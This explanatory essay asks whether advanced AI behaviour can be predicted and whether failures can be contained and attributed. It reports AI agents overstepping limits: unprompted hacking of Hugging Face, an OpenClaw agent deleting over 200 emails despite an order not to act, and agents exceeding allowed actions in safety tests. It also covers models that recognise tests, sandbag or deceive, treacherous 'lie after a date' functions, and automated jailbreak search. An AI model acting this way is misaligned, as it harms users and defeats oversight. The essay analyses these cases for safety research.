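# Can the behaviour of advanced AI be predicted, and can failures be contained and attributed if it cannot?

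## What prediction, containment and attribution each require

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines an AI system as predictable to the extent that people can say what it will do. Predictability matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running code or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, although no human had told them to. Anthropic, Meta and Google then reported break-ins by their own models (Karadeglija, 2026, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*).

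Researchers disagree about what follows if nobody can fully answer the question. Some conclude that such systems can never be safe. Others think a partial answer is enough, or that safety depends less on the answer than on keeping failures small (containment) and finding out what failed and who is responsible (attribution).

A small example shows how these requirements differ. A company lets an agent tidy a shared mailbox, where it may file or delete messages. The agent runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. An employee gives it instructions in ordinary English.

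### Why nobody can read off what a learned system will do

A traditional mail filter follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as "delete anything from this address after 90 days", so anyone who can read the rule knows what will happen to a given message. The mailbox agent is a learned system, which means its behaviour comes from training on data. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and none of those numbers is a rule about invoices. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the Centre for Future Generations, calls such models "grown, not built". *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes their behaviour as "developed experimentally" over a large but limited set of examples, which leaves the inner workings opaque.

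The trouble starts before training, because often nobody can write down what the system should do. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, whose specification would have to state that job in precise mathematical terms. "Worthless message" is no easier to define than "human". Training may also add behaviours that nobody specified, and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists detecting these as an open challenge. A general-purpose model does not even have a single task to specify, according to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model do, but the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens still called the models "very difficult to understand" in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026).

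### Four strengths of prediction

Exact prediction means saying in advance which action a system will take in every situation. For the mailbox, it means knowing which messages the agent will delete, including ones nobody has written yet. A company could learn today's deletions by running a copy of the agent on today's mail, if the copy had the same settings, history and random numbers, but that would not tell it what the agent will do with tomorrow's mail. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) calls this kind of prediction impossible for systems smarter than people.

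Even partial prediction is useful. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt ask how far an observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour and use them to predict what it will do in new situations. They call an agent "weakly predictable" in a situation if at least one available action is provably worse than another by the agent's own beliefs and preferences. The observer can then rule out that action without knowing which of the others the agent will take.

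People can predict the outcome an AI will reach without predicting the steps it will take. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know its next move but could predict that it would try to win. Being unsure what a more capable agent will do, but confident of the result it will reach, is called Vingean uncertainty. Such a prediction requires knowing the agent's goal and competence, but not its route. The company might confidently predict that the inbox will hold fewer than 500 messages by Friday, and it would be right whether the agent had filed everything sensibly or deleted it all. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security, made a similar point about the Hugging Face break-in, saying that the system treated the internet as "just another obstacle to overcome in pursuit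 of its goal". Knowing that goal would not have been enough to predict that the system would go through another company's servers.

A statistical forecast is an estimate of how often a kind of behaviour will occur under stated conditions of use. For example, one might forecast that about three of every thousand messages an agent deletes will be ones we needed, as long as the mail resembles last spring's, without being able to tell which three. Such a forecast can be made by counting, without understanding how the model works inside. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of several agents, the agents took actions they should not have taken in 10 of 122 tests, or about 8 per cent, according to Science News Explores' *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree*. Someone who knew that rate beforehand still could not have predicted which ten tests they would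 be.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* supplies a measure that makes the difference exact. Take a family *F* of forecasting methods that fit within some budget of data and computing power. Each method states a probability *p* for an outcome, and a scoring rule *S* penalises it according to how far *p* lay from what happened, *v*. The unpredictability of the system is the average penalty of the best method in the family:

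*Q* = min over *F* of E[ *S*(*p*, *v*) ]

A system can therefore be unpredictable for one forecaster and fairly predictable for another with more data. Part of *Q* may remain however large the forecaster's budget is. Suppose the agent deletes a certain newsletter with probability 0.7, because the language model chooses its words partly at random. The best forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 every time. The average squared error is then 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21, whereas exact prediction would score 0. Yet the same forecaster can predict that the agent will delete about 7,000 of 10,000 copies of the newsletter and, if the draws are independent, will seldom be wrong by more than a hundred.

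An overall success rate can also be broken down by circumstance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* imagines six self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5 per cent of journeys. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a passenger can tell before setting off whether to trust it, while another's follow no simple pattern. Similarly, a mailbox agent that goes wrong only on mail in Dutch is more useful than one that goes wrong just as often but on any kind of mail, because the company can keep Dutch mail away from it.

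The remaining strength of prediction is the bound, a limit that behaviour or harm will not exceed, whatever the system chooses to do. If the mail server allows at most 50 deletions an hour, the agent can delete at most 1,200 messages a day. To be sure of that, one has to understand the server and the agent's permissions, but hardly anything about the agent itself. Physical law sets similar bounds without anyone having to enforce them. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemistry.

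"Bound" has a second use in safety engineering that is easy to confuse with this one. For Bloomfield and Rushby, assurance is a justified claim that failures "will not exceed some bound", and they mean a bound on frequency, such as no more than one failure in a million demands. Risk is severity multiplied by frequency, so a limit on either helps. A cap enforced by the server limits the severity of the agent's errors. A limit on their frequency has to rest on evidence about the agent, and in that respect it is a very demanding statistical forecast.

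Someone who could predict an agent's exact actions, and who also knew what mail was coming, could work out the outcome, the rate of mistakes and the largest possible loss. The exact actions can't be worked out from any of these three. In that sense, each requires less knowledge of the agent than exact prediction does. But forecasting the rate of mistakes requires knowledge of the conditions of use, and bounding the loss requires knowledge of the systems around the agent. If that knowledge is wrong, the forecast or the bound can fail even when everything believed about the agent is true.

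### Containment

Containment means keeping a failure from spreading beyond a limit set in advance. Many writers use the word more narrowly, to mean isolating the system itself. In an open letter reported by Karadeglija, scientists call for "high-assurance containment" through sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and disconnection from the internet. Isolation is one way to set a limit, but a mailbox agent needs access to real mail to be useful, so its failures must be limited in other ways.

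Engineers distinguish the stages at which someone can intervene. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, a fault is the cause, an error is the incorrect internal state it produces, and a failure is the resulting departure from expected behaviour. In the mailbox, the fault might be a quirk of training that makes suppliers' invoices look like advertising. The error is a "delete" mark against an invoice, and the failure is the missing invoice. A guard, a program that checks an output before anyone uses it, could catch the mark. So could a monitor, which watches actions as they happen and can stop each one. If both miss it, the company can still make the failure safe, as when a failed train comes to a halt.

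Suppose the company can recover deleted messages from a bin for 30 days, and the cap of 50 deletions an hour holds. If the agent starts deleting the wrong messages and someone notices a week later, the company has at most 8,400 messages to restore and has lost none permanently. If nobody checks for 30 days, the company starts to lose messages permanently, at up to 1,200 a day. The company can limit the damage this way without predicting which messages the agent would delete, but someone must check the bin at least every 30 days, and the company must accept that the cap will delay legitimate deletions on busy days.

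All this assumes that the cap and the bin are barriers, meaning that they stop or limit a failure independently of the part that failed. An instruction to the agent is not a barrier in this sense. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, told an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks. A forecast based on those weeks would have been sound for the test inbox but not for the real one.

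Barriers can also fail together. If one administrator's password both lifts the cap and empties the bin, an agent that obtains it can defeat both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A barrier also covers only the harm it was designed for. Neither the cap nor the bin stops an agent from forwarding a confidential message to a stranger, and that disclosure can't be undone. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a similar limit on their own approach, acknowledging that recovery after failure is not directly applicable where the harm would be irreversible or existential.

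Companies already act as though their agents may do things they shouldn't. They restrict what agents can do and which systems they can reach, as Das and Aryan (2026) found in *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*. Das and Aryan cite an Infosys and HfS Research report on 500 large enterprises, in which almost 60 per cent said their most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks. Only 12 per cent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

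### Attribution

Attribution has two halves. Tracing follows a failure back to the system and the cause behind it. Responsibility settles who must answer for it.

Tracing the mailbox deletions requires a log that records which agent made each one and which user instructed it. The agent must not be able to alter this log, because it could otherwise damage the log in the course of the same failure. Commercial versions exist. Raj Ananthanpillai recommends "human bound" tokens that tie an employee to an agent's actions in IT Brew's *Should IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?*, though he runs an identity-verification company and so has an interest in the matter.

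Without such a record, the victim may know that an agent did the damage but not whose agent it was. According to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent system had caused a security incident, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were behind it. Another law firm, Trowers & Hamlins, adds that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models they were.

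Identifying which system failed is also easier than identifying why. Yue knew at once which agent had emptied her inbox, but the reason was harder to establish. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she suggests that her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, in which an agent compresses the record of its session to make room for more. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but acknowledged that she might have missed one. Deciding between these explanations would require a record of the text in the model's context at the time, because a log of the agent's deletions would not be enough.

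A complete record does not settle who is responsible. The log may show that an employee gave the instruction, but not whether the employee, the employer, the firm that sold the agent or the developer that trained the model should answer for the lost invoice. Where liability depends on whether a risk was foreseeable, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes asking whether any available and conceivable diligent method could have predicted the harm, even if the designers did not. The physicist Neil Johnson worries that ignorance could instead become an excuse, with any harm being "nobody's fault" if nobody knows how the systems work, as he says in Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue*. Tracing a failure does not depend on foresight, but assigning liability often does. Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not one was careless, would remove most of that dependence.

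### Three views and where they part

Yampolskiy and the philosopher Marcus Arvan, who wrote *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* for Scientific American, hold that nobody can reliably predict the behaviour of advanced AI, so its safety cannot be guaranteed. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more cautiously that the prediction problem "may be insoluble". *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* takes the view that one can forecast safety and success well enough without forecasting every action. Bellot and colleagues study the related question of how much an agent's past behaviour reveals about its future choices. Another view is that safety can rest on containing failures and answering for them. On the engineering side, Bloomfield and Rushby want to put as little trust as possible in the learned component. The Centre for Future Generations includes liability among the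 layers of governance it recommends, on the grounds that testing alone cannot suffice.

They disagree first about mathematics. Theorems show that no algorithm can answer certain questions for every program, but people disagree about how much this matters to someone who needs an answer about one program, or only a rate. They also disagree about how good forecasts are, especially when conditions change as they did between Yue's two inboxes, and about how rare a failure testing can rule out before a system goes into use. The case for containment depends on whether barriers hold against a system that can search for ways around them. The case for attribution depends on whether investigators can trace a harm to its cause, and whether anyone is then legally required to pay for it.

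## The view that advanced AI behaviour cannot be predicted

### Yampolskiy's proof

In 2019, Yampolskiy published a short proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. If someone could predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions by working out what the system would do and doing it, and would therefore be as smart as the system. This contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Yampolskiy adds that the conclusion holds even for someone who knows the system's final goals.

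This is partly right, because an amateur who could always name a great investor's next trade, unaided and in the same time, would make just as much money. But the proof leaves out help and time, and both matter. Suppose the investor is a language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, and the amateur has its code. The model does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce each word. Someone doing one of these per second by hand would need more than 6,000 years to predict the first word, but would get it right without being as smart as the model. Running a copy of the model would predict the word quickly, also without making the amateur any smarter. So the inference fails for a predictor who has more time, the code or a copy.

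Yampolskiy could answer that running a copy is not prediction. He cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, according to which nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. But this answer replaces the original claim with the claim that no short cut exists. That is also true of some very unintelligent programs, so the argument no longer depends on who is smarter. Running a copy can also be dangerous in practice, since a copy with access to the real world could do the harm its owner hoped to foresee.

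Even for a person predicting without help, the proof shows only that there is at least one decision they can't predict, because its contradiction comes from assuming that they can predict all of the system's decisions. The decision they can't predict might be a minor one, such as the choice of a font. Someone could predict 999 of every 1,000 decisions correctly and still be less smart than the system, if the system's superiority shows in the remaining one.

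Yampolskiy concedes much of this. He writes that unpredictability does not rule out statistical analysis that beats chance, but limits how good such analysis can be, especially for very capable systems in new domains. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some grids are predictable at a coarser scale even when the only way to predict single cells is to run every step.

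Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by "Bayesian surprise", the amount by which an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Tossing a fair coin produces almost none, because the result teaches the observer nothing new about the coin, while a strategy nobody had imagined produces a lot. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the system and the observer, but he does not derive this rule. Vingean uncertainty implies that the rule fits a system's actions better than the results it reaches.

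Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100 per cent safe. This conclusion needs a further premise, because an agent can be both unpredictable and harmless. If the mailbox agent can file messages but cannot delete them, nobody can predict which folder it will put an invoice in, but the invoice will still be in the mailbox. Yampolskiy's premise is that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe. It is not obvious that anyone can infer which path a system will take from the number of unsafe ones, and Arvan's argument has the same problem.

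### Arvan's dated example

Arvan's argument applies to existing language models as well as to superintelligence, because it concerns what tests can show. People can type anything into a chatbot, so testers see only a tiny share of the situations it may encounter. They also cannot safely create some situations, such as one where a model has real control of critical infrastructure. They have to extrapolate from the situations they can test, and Arvan thinks they can never do so reliably.

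In a Scientific American article of 27 January 2025, he gives the example of two functions a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both fit every observation made before that date, so no research could have told them apart until it was too late.

The date in the example, 1 January 2026, has now passed. No AI gained power over humanity at that midnight, so a model that had learned the second function would have kept telling the truth, and its honesty since then is no evidence against that function. The example is easier to check without the clause about power, because a model that has told the truth throughout 2026 did not learn to start lying on 1 January. But Arvan can change the date to 2027, and next year to 2028, and each year that passes rules out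 only one of infinitely many such functions.

It would be a mistake to conclude that a year of honesty teaches us nothing. Suppose someone thinks it as likely as not that a model will start lying on some date, and puts half of that probability on dates before 2027. If the model is still truthful when 2027 begins, the probability of a later switch falls from one half to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3.

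However someone distributes the probability of a switch to dishonesty over future dates, enough years of honest behaviour will make a later switch as improbable as one likes, though never impossible. Treating all future years as equally likely does not avoid this, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity, never to 1. The same reasoning gives no reassurance about triggers that an AI has not yet encountered, such as gaining real power.

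Testers also do not need to wait for the date to arrive, because a model whose training has finished usually learns the date from its input. A tester in 2025 could have told it that 2026 had begun. Arvan would answer that models recognise tests and behave well in them, but that is an empirical claim that requires separate evidence.

### Goodman's riddle, bridges and people

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a similar puzzle about emeralds. Something is "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the grue hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

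*The Kripkenstein Paradox* (Yablo 2011) discusses three related puzzles. Hume asked why the future should resemble the past at all. Goodman asked why we expect it to resemble the past in greenness rather than "grueness". The third puzzle, from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, is what makes a speaker's word "green" mean green and not grue. Arvan draws on both Goodman and Kripke in the longer version of his argument, published in *AI & Society*. He puts the model in the speaker's place and argues that no finite record of its outputs settles which rule it follows.

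Nobody responds to Goodman by expecting blue emeralds, but it is hard to say why not. Preferring "green" because it is simpler and doesn't mention a date doesn't settle the matter, since someone who grew up speaking of "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) proposes characterising the complexity of a theory's assumptions together with what people can measure directly. This seems promising for the emeralds, since people can see that a stone is green but also need a calendar to tell that it is grue.

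Whatever its solution, the riddle applies to everything people learn from experience. Load tests showing that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes also fit the hypothesis that it will do so until next January and then collapse. Twenty years of honesty from a colleague also fit the hypothesis that the colleague will start lying next January. If the mere existence of such alternatives meant that nobody could know whether a model was safe, nobody could know whether a bridge was safe either. Arvan embraces the comparison with people and recommends that society deal with AI as it deals with them, by deterring and correcting bad behaviour. But that remedy depends on the same kind of inference, because all the evidence that fines deter theft also fits the hypothesis that they will stop deterring it next January.

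The best part of Arvan's case is a difference between language models and bridges. According to Scientific American, language models can tell when they are being tested, give the answers they predict will satisfy the experimenters, and sometimes hide what they can do. If a model behaves differently under test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use, even for someone who isn't worried by the emerald problem. How weak they are depends on the model and the test, and can't be worked out by counting the functions that fit the data.

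A model also differs from an emerald, this time in the tester's favour. Once training has ended, the model is a finite list of numbers that its developer can read, and those numbers determine the function it computes, which gives the probability of every output for every possible input. But nobody can check that function for every input, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 words alone.

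*Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, a defence of research into how networks work inside, argues that understanding a system's overall organisation would let people anticipate what it does in unexplored contexts. A model that lied from a certain date would need some mechanism that responds to dates, which researchers could look for. Arvan objects that researchers interpret the parts of a network by observing it in a limited number of cases, so their interpretation is as open to alternatives as any test result. This objection is stronger when researchers name a part after the inputs that activate it than when they can follow the arithmetic from input to output. A system that keeps learning after release may also change in ways that an earlier inspection could not have found.

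### From counting functions to probabilities

Arvan concludes in AI & Society that an AI is always vastly more likely to be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human values, than aligned. He argues that this holds whatever the evidence, because infinitely more misaligned functions than aligned ones fit the data. This is a stronger claim than that tests cannot exclude misalignment.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticised this kind of step in a different argument, that training will probably produce AIs which feign good behaviour in pursuit of other goals because there are more possible AIs of that kind. They reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn to add.

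Neural networks trained to add two four-digit numbers generalise to problems outside their training set. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10^430,100,828 ways of assigning a sum to every pair. Researchers trained a network on only 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 assignments get all 992 right, and the share of those that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Someone who treated every assignment as equally likely would therefore wrongly be almost certain that the network would fail on new problems.

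Networks can also learn the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on other data. These networks scored no better than chance on new examples, although their internal numbers were often close to those of good networks. Networks of the same kind scored 98.5 per cent on new examples after ordinary training. So training heavily favours some functions over others, and counting the functions does not show which.

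*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of theorems about what AI cannot do, describes the "No Free Lunch" theorems as a formal version of Goodman's riddle. Roughly, they show that if we average over all possible functions with equal weight, no learning method does better than any other on examples it has not seen, so nobody could learn anything from data if equal weights were right.

Equal weighting also gives different answers depending on how one lists the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random on the circumference, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random in the disc. Nobody can say which answer is right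 without knowing how the chord is chosen. Similarly, estimating how probable a misaligned function is requires knowing how training selects functions.

This defeats the claim that misalignment is always more probable, but it doesn't show that misalignment is improbable. Adding new pairs of numbers is much like adding the old ones, and Arvan is worried about situations quite unlike the tests. Belrose and Pope themselves call it a major open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations. They also discuss the puzzle that natural selection could not favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, as long as most black dots were flies. They take this to show that frogs do well enough without a precisely defined goal. That is true while the frogs' environment stays the same, but Arvan is concerned with what happens when it changes.

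Joe Carlsmith, whose report Belrose and Pope were criticising, favours a weaker argument. He argues that if training could produce a deceptive AI in many ways, and nobody has a good account of why it won't, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is "not especially principled". It is still a better use of Arvan's point than the infinite count, because evidence about training can change how much weight the possibility deserves.

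### The prediction problem

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that safety requires solving the "prediction problem", which is to find a method for determining whether running a given AI will lead to an acceptable outcome. The set of acceptable outcomes might be those in which humanity survives, or those in which the system never lies to its operators. The method need not forecast every action. They consider this problem more basic than alignment, which means giving AI systems values that match our own, because nobody can know that a system is aligned without knowing what it will tend to do.

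The two writers argue that we cannot rely on knowing a system's goals instead of predicting its behaviour. If a goal is a summary of behaviour, as when we say that rabbits like carrots, meaning that they tend to eat them, we must already know the behaviour to know the goal. If the goal is something the system picked up in training, we may be wrong about it. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers believe it has learned to solve labyrinths, until someone gives it red paint and it starts painting the floor. A goal that engineers had written directly into the system would solve the problem, but the most promising systems do not have such goals, and the writers see no sign that future ones will.

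This is persuasive about knowledge. A system could be aligned without anyone being able to show it, but a developer deciding whether to release it needs to be able to show it. The reply does not establish that the problem is insoluble, however, and for that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need another argument. They don't rest the case on the halting problem (the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop), since a parallel argument would count against reliable calculators. Instead they argue from self-prediction:

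1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation before deliberating.
2. If a method existed for predicting whether a sufficiently intelligent system is safe, the system could apply the method to itself, and would then know the result of its deliberation in advance.
3. So no such method exists.

The first premise rests on the intuition, as its proponents acknowledge, that a decision depends on weighing reasons and that nothing can replace the weighing. But people seem able to be certain of some decisions beforehand. Most of us know that we will not poison a neighbour's dog, however long we think about it. A system that read the forecast and then did the opposite would create a real contradiction, but it would have to be inclined to defy forecasts, and neither premise includes the claim that every intelligent system is.

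The second premise assumes that the method is simpler than the system, so that the system can run it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider two ways to prevent the system from doing so. Engineers might build a system that cannot examine itself, for example by hiding its code from it, or they might find a predictor that is more complex than the system without being intelligent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that either is feasible but do not prove that it isn't.

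Their largest concession is that people can predict some things with high confidence without thinking them through, such as that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The argument therefore rules out only certainty, and it may still be possible to forecast that a system will very probably be safe. They reply that when the stakes are high, such a forecast would need a provable margin of error, and they know of no reliable method for producing one for these systems. They also appeal to the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which they take to mean that anything controlling a system must have the same structure as that system. A controller for a dangerous AI would then be as complex as the AI and just as hard to predict. That reading seems too strong to me as an account of control in general. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring only the room's temperature. A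 controller needs to track only what affects the outcome it controls, which may be far less than the whole system.

Kuhn later restated the case in *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, which treats the self-prediction argument as "inessential" and relies more on the halting problem. One commenter replied that the lack of a guarantee was already well known, and that most people working on alignment had given up on guarantees long ago. Kuhn answered that they should still be more pessimistic, because methods such as training on human feedback do not make a system any easier to predict.

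### Mistakes that nobody can efficiently bound

The remaining argument is mathematical and narrower. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, ask whether anyone can predict how many mistakes a model will make in answering a restricted request, such as a request for help with something harmful. They assume that training has made the model capable of a safe response, and that it learns only from the text it is given, without changing its parameters.

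They treat writing the response as a guessing game. At each step the model considers a token (a word or piece of a word) and decides whether it belongs in the response. It makes a mistake whenever its decision differs from what the safest response would contain. Let *C* be the set of safe responses and *M*(*C*) the largest number of mistakes the model can make on them. A theorem by Nick Littlestone gives

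*M*(*C*) ≥ Ldim(*C*),

where Ldim(*C*), the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes that an opponent choosing the questions can force on the best possible player. Suppose there are eight candidate responses and every question splits the remaining candidates in half. Whatever the player guesses, the opponent can declare it wrong, leaving four candidates, then two, then one. The player makes three mistakes, so the dimension is 3.

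The dimension is hard to calculate for large sets. Manurangsi and Rubinstein showed in 2017 that no algorithm can approximate it to within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Their proof assumes that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve. Spelda and Stritecky infer that nobody can efficiently predict the mistake bound for a model's safe responses, and that people must generate a response and inspect it to learn whether it is safe.

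The theorem is sound, but it applies only loosely to real models. It rules out an efficient method that works for every set of responses, but some sets may be easy. The dimension also always has a crude upper limit, because each forced mistake leaves at most half of the candidates. With a million safe responses, the dimension is at most 19. That limit applies to the best possible player, and an actual language model may do much worse. Counting mistaken tokens also doesn't measure harm, because a response can differ from the safest one in twenty harmless words, or in a single "not" that reverses its meaning.

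Most importantly, the Littlestone dimension, which the theorem shows is hard to approximate, measures a worst case. A company can send a model 10,000 restricted requests and count the unsafe answers without calculating it. The count might mislead the company if attackers later send different requests, but not because the Littlestone dimension is hard to approximate.

### What the authors infer for safety

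Spelda and Stritecky draw the most hopeful conclusion. Attackers cannot approximate the mistake bound either, so they may find it hard to make a model produce a particular unsafe response in a predictable way, which Spelda and Stritecky call "safety symmetry". If developers keep the safe responses secret from attackers, legitimate users can test and repair the model with information that attackers lack. Spelda and Stritecky see this as a reason to invest more in alignment, though they recognise that secrecy makes it harder to give the public a say in what counts as safe. However, an attacker who can keep trying until something works may not need to predict anything. Spelda and Stritecky describe earlier work by Zou and colleagues, who automated the search for strings of text that make models answer harmful requests, and found strings that worked on several models.

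In 2019 Yampolskiy encouraged people to strive for safer AI, but he was more pessimistic a year later. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) adds that where humanity's survival is at stake, anything short of complete safety is not enough. This is a judgement about acceptable risk, which the proof does not establish. A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-billion chance both fall short of complete safety, yet anyone deciding whether to build a system would want to know which they faced. The paper also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy agrees that the problem deserves detailed study first, and accepts that people can fully verify something as simple as a program that plays noughts and crosses.

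Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy a system that might reach general intelligence. If the prediction problem is insoluble, they want safety research to aim at preventing such systems, which would mean identifying dangerous research and stopping it. They point to nuclear weapons as evidence that political will can slow the spread of a technology. But as computers improve, enforcement might require legal limits on the power of personal computers, widespread surveillance or hardware controls, and they find none of these appealing. They also say that their argument, in its present form, should not discourage any safety research. Kuhn draws a comparison with fire, which people made safe by choosing where to use it and for what.

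Arvan concludes that adequate behaviour can come only from the means society uses on people: police, the military, and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. Yampolskiy quotes the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, who takes nearly the opposite view, that unpredictability makes the law very unlikely to deter the right things. Deterrence works on someone who has something to lose, expects to get caught, and faces an authority strong enough to impose the penalty. The model in Arvan's example starts lying only once it has power over humanity, and by then no police force could punish it. Policing has a better chance against systems that misbehave while they are still weak enough to stop.

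## The view that enough can be predicted

Someone who can't predict a system's individual actions may still know a good deal about it. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, which has about 10^25 molecules. Nobody can predict a molecule's chaotic path beyond a few collisions, but anyone can predict that the room will stay at about 20 degrees if the heating is kept at that temperature. Some people hope for similar knowledge of AI. They agree with Yampolskiy that nobody will foresee every decision of a very capable system, but they think people can predict enough else about it.

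### The chess engine

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* illustrates Vingean uncertainty with the chess program Stockfish 17. A weak player can predict that Stockfish will win but not which moves it will make. This seems odd, because chess has no hidden rules and the moves completely determine the result.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a thought experiment in which you play chess against Deep Blue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random according to your probabilities. For any single move, your probabilities are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

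Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, and in every position three moves look equally good to you but only one is strong. You give each move a probability of 1/3. Deep Blue finds the strong move nearly every time, while RandomBlue, picking among the three at random, has a chance of (1/3)^40, or less than one in 10^19, of finding all 40. Your probabilities leave out your knowledge that Deep Blue will probably play the strong move, whichever that is. You can know this without knowing the move only because you know the rules of chess but haven't worked out all their consequences. Someone who had worked them out could see which move was strong.

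If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably a blunder, and you expect to win sooner. An unlikely move by Deep Blue probably means it has found something you missed, so you expect to lose sooner.

All this assumes that you know what the program is trying to do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that we can know this about learned systems. Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goal from the results it has repeatedly brought about. It also points out that we may know an agent's methods better than its goals. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power without knowing what the power was for. Yampolskiy agrees to the extent that he expects all sufficiently intelligent agents to converge on the same intermediate goals.

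But by the same reasoning, we can predict that a capable system with a bad goal will achieve it. If the mailbox agent is very good at reducing the number of messages and has no other goal, we should confidently expect an empty mailbox. A more capable agent would make this prediction more reliable and the result worse.

The chess example is also unusually constrained. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only while the program can't act outside the game, and imagines one that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. That example is fanciful, but the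 agents that broke into Hugging Face also went outside the task they had been given.

### Replies to Vinge

Vingean uncertainty takes its name from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it. In a 1993 essay, Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would put an opaque wall across the future. Several critics answered him in 1998, and Yampolskiy quotes two, Michael Nielsen and Nick Bostrom.

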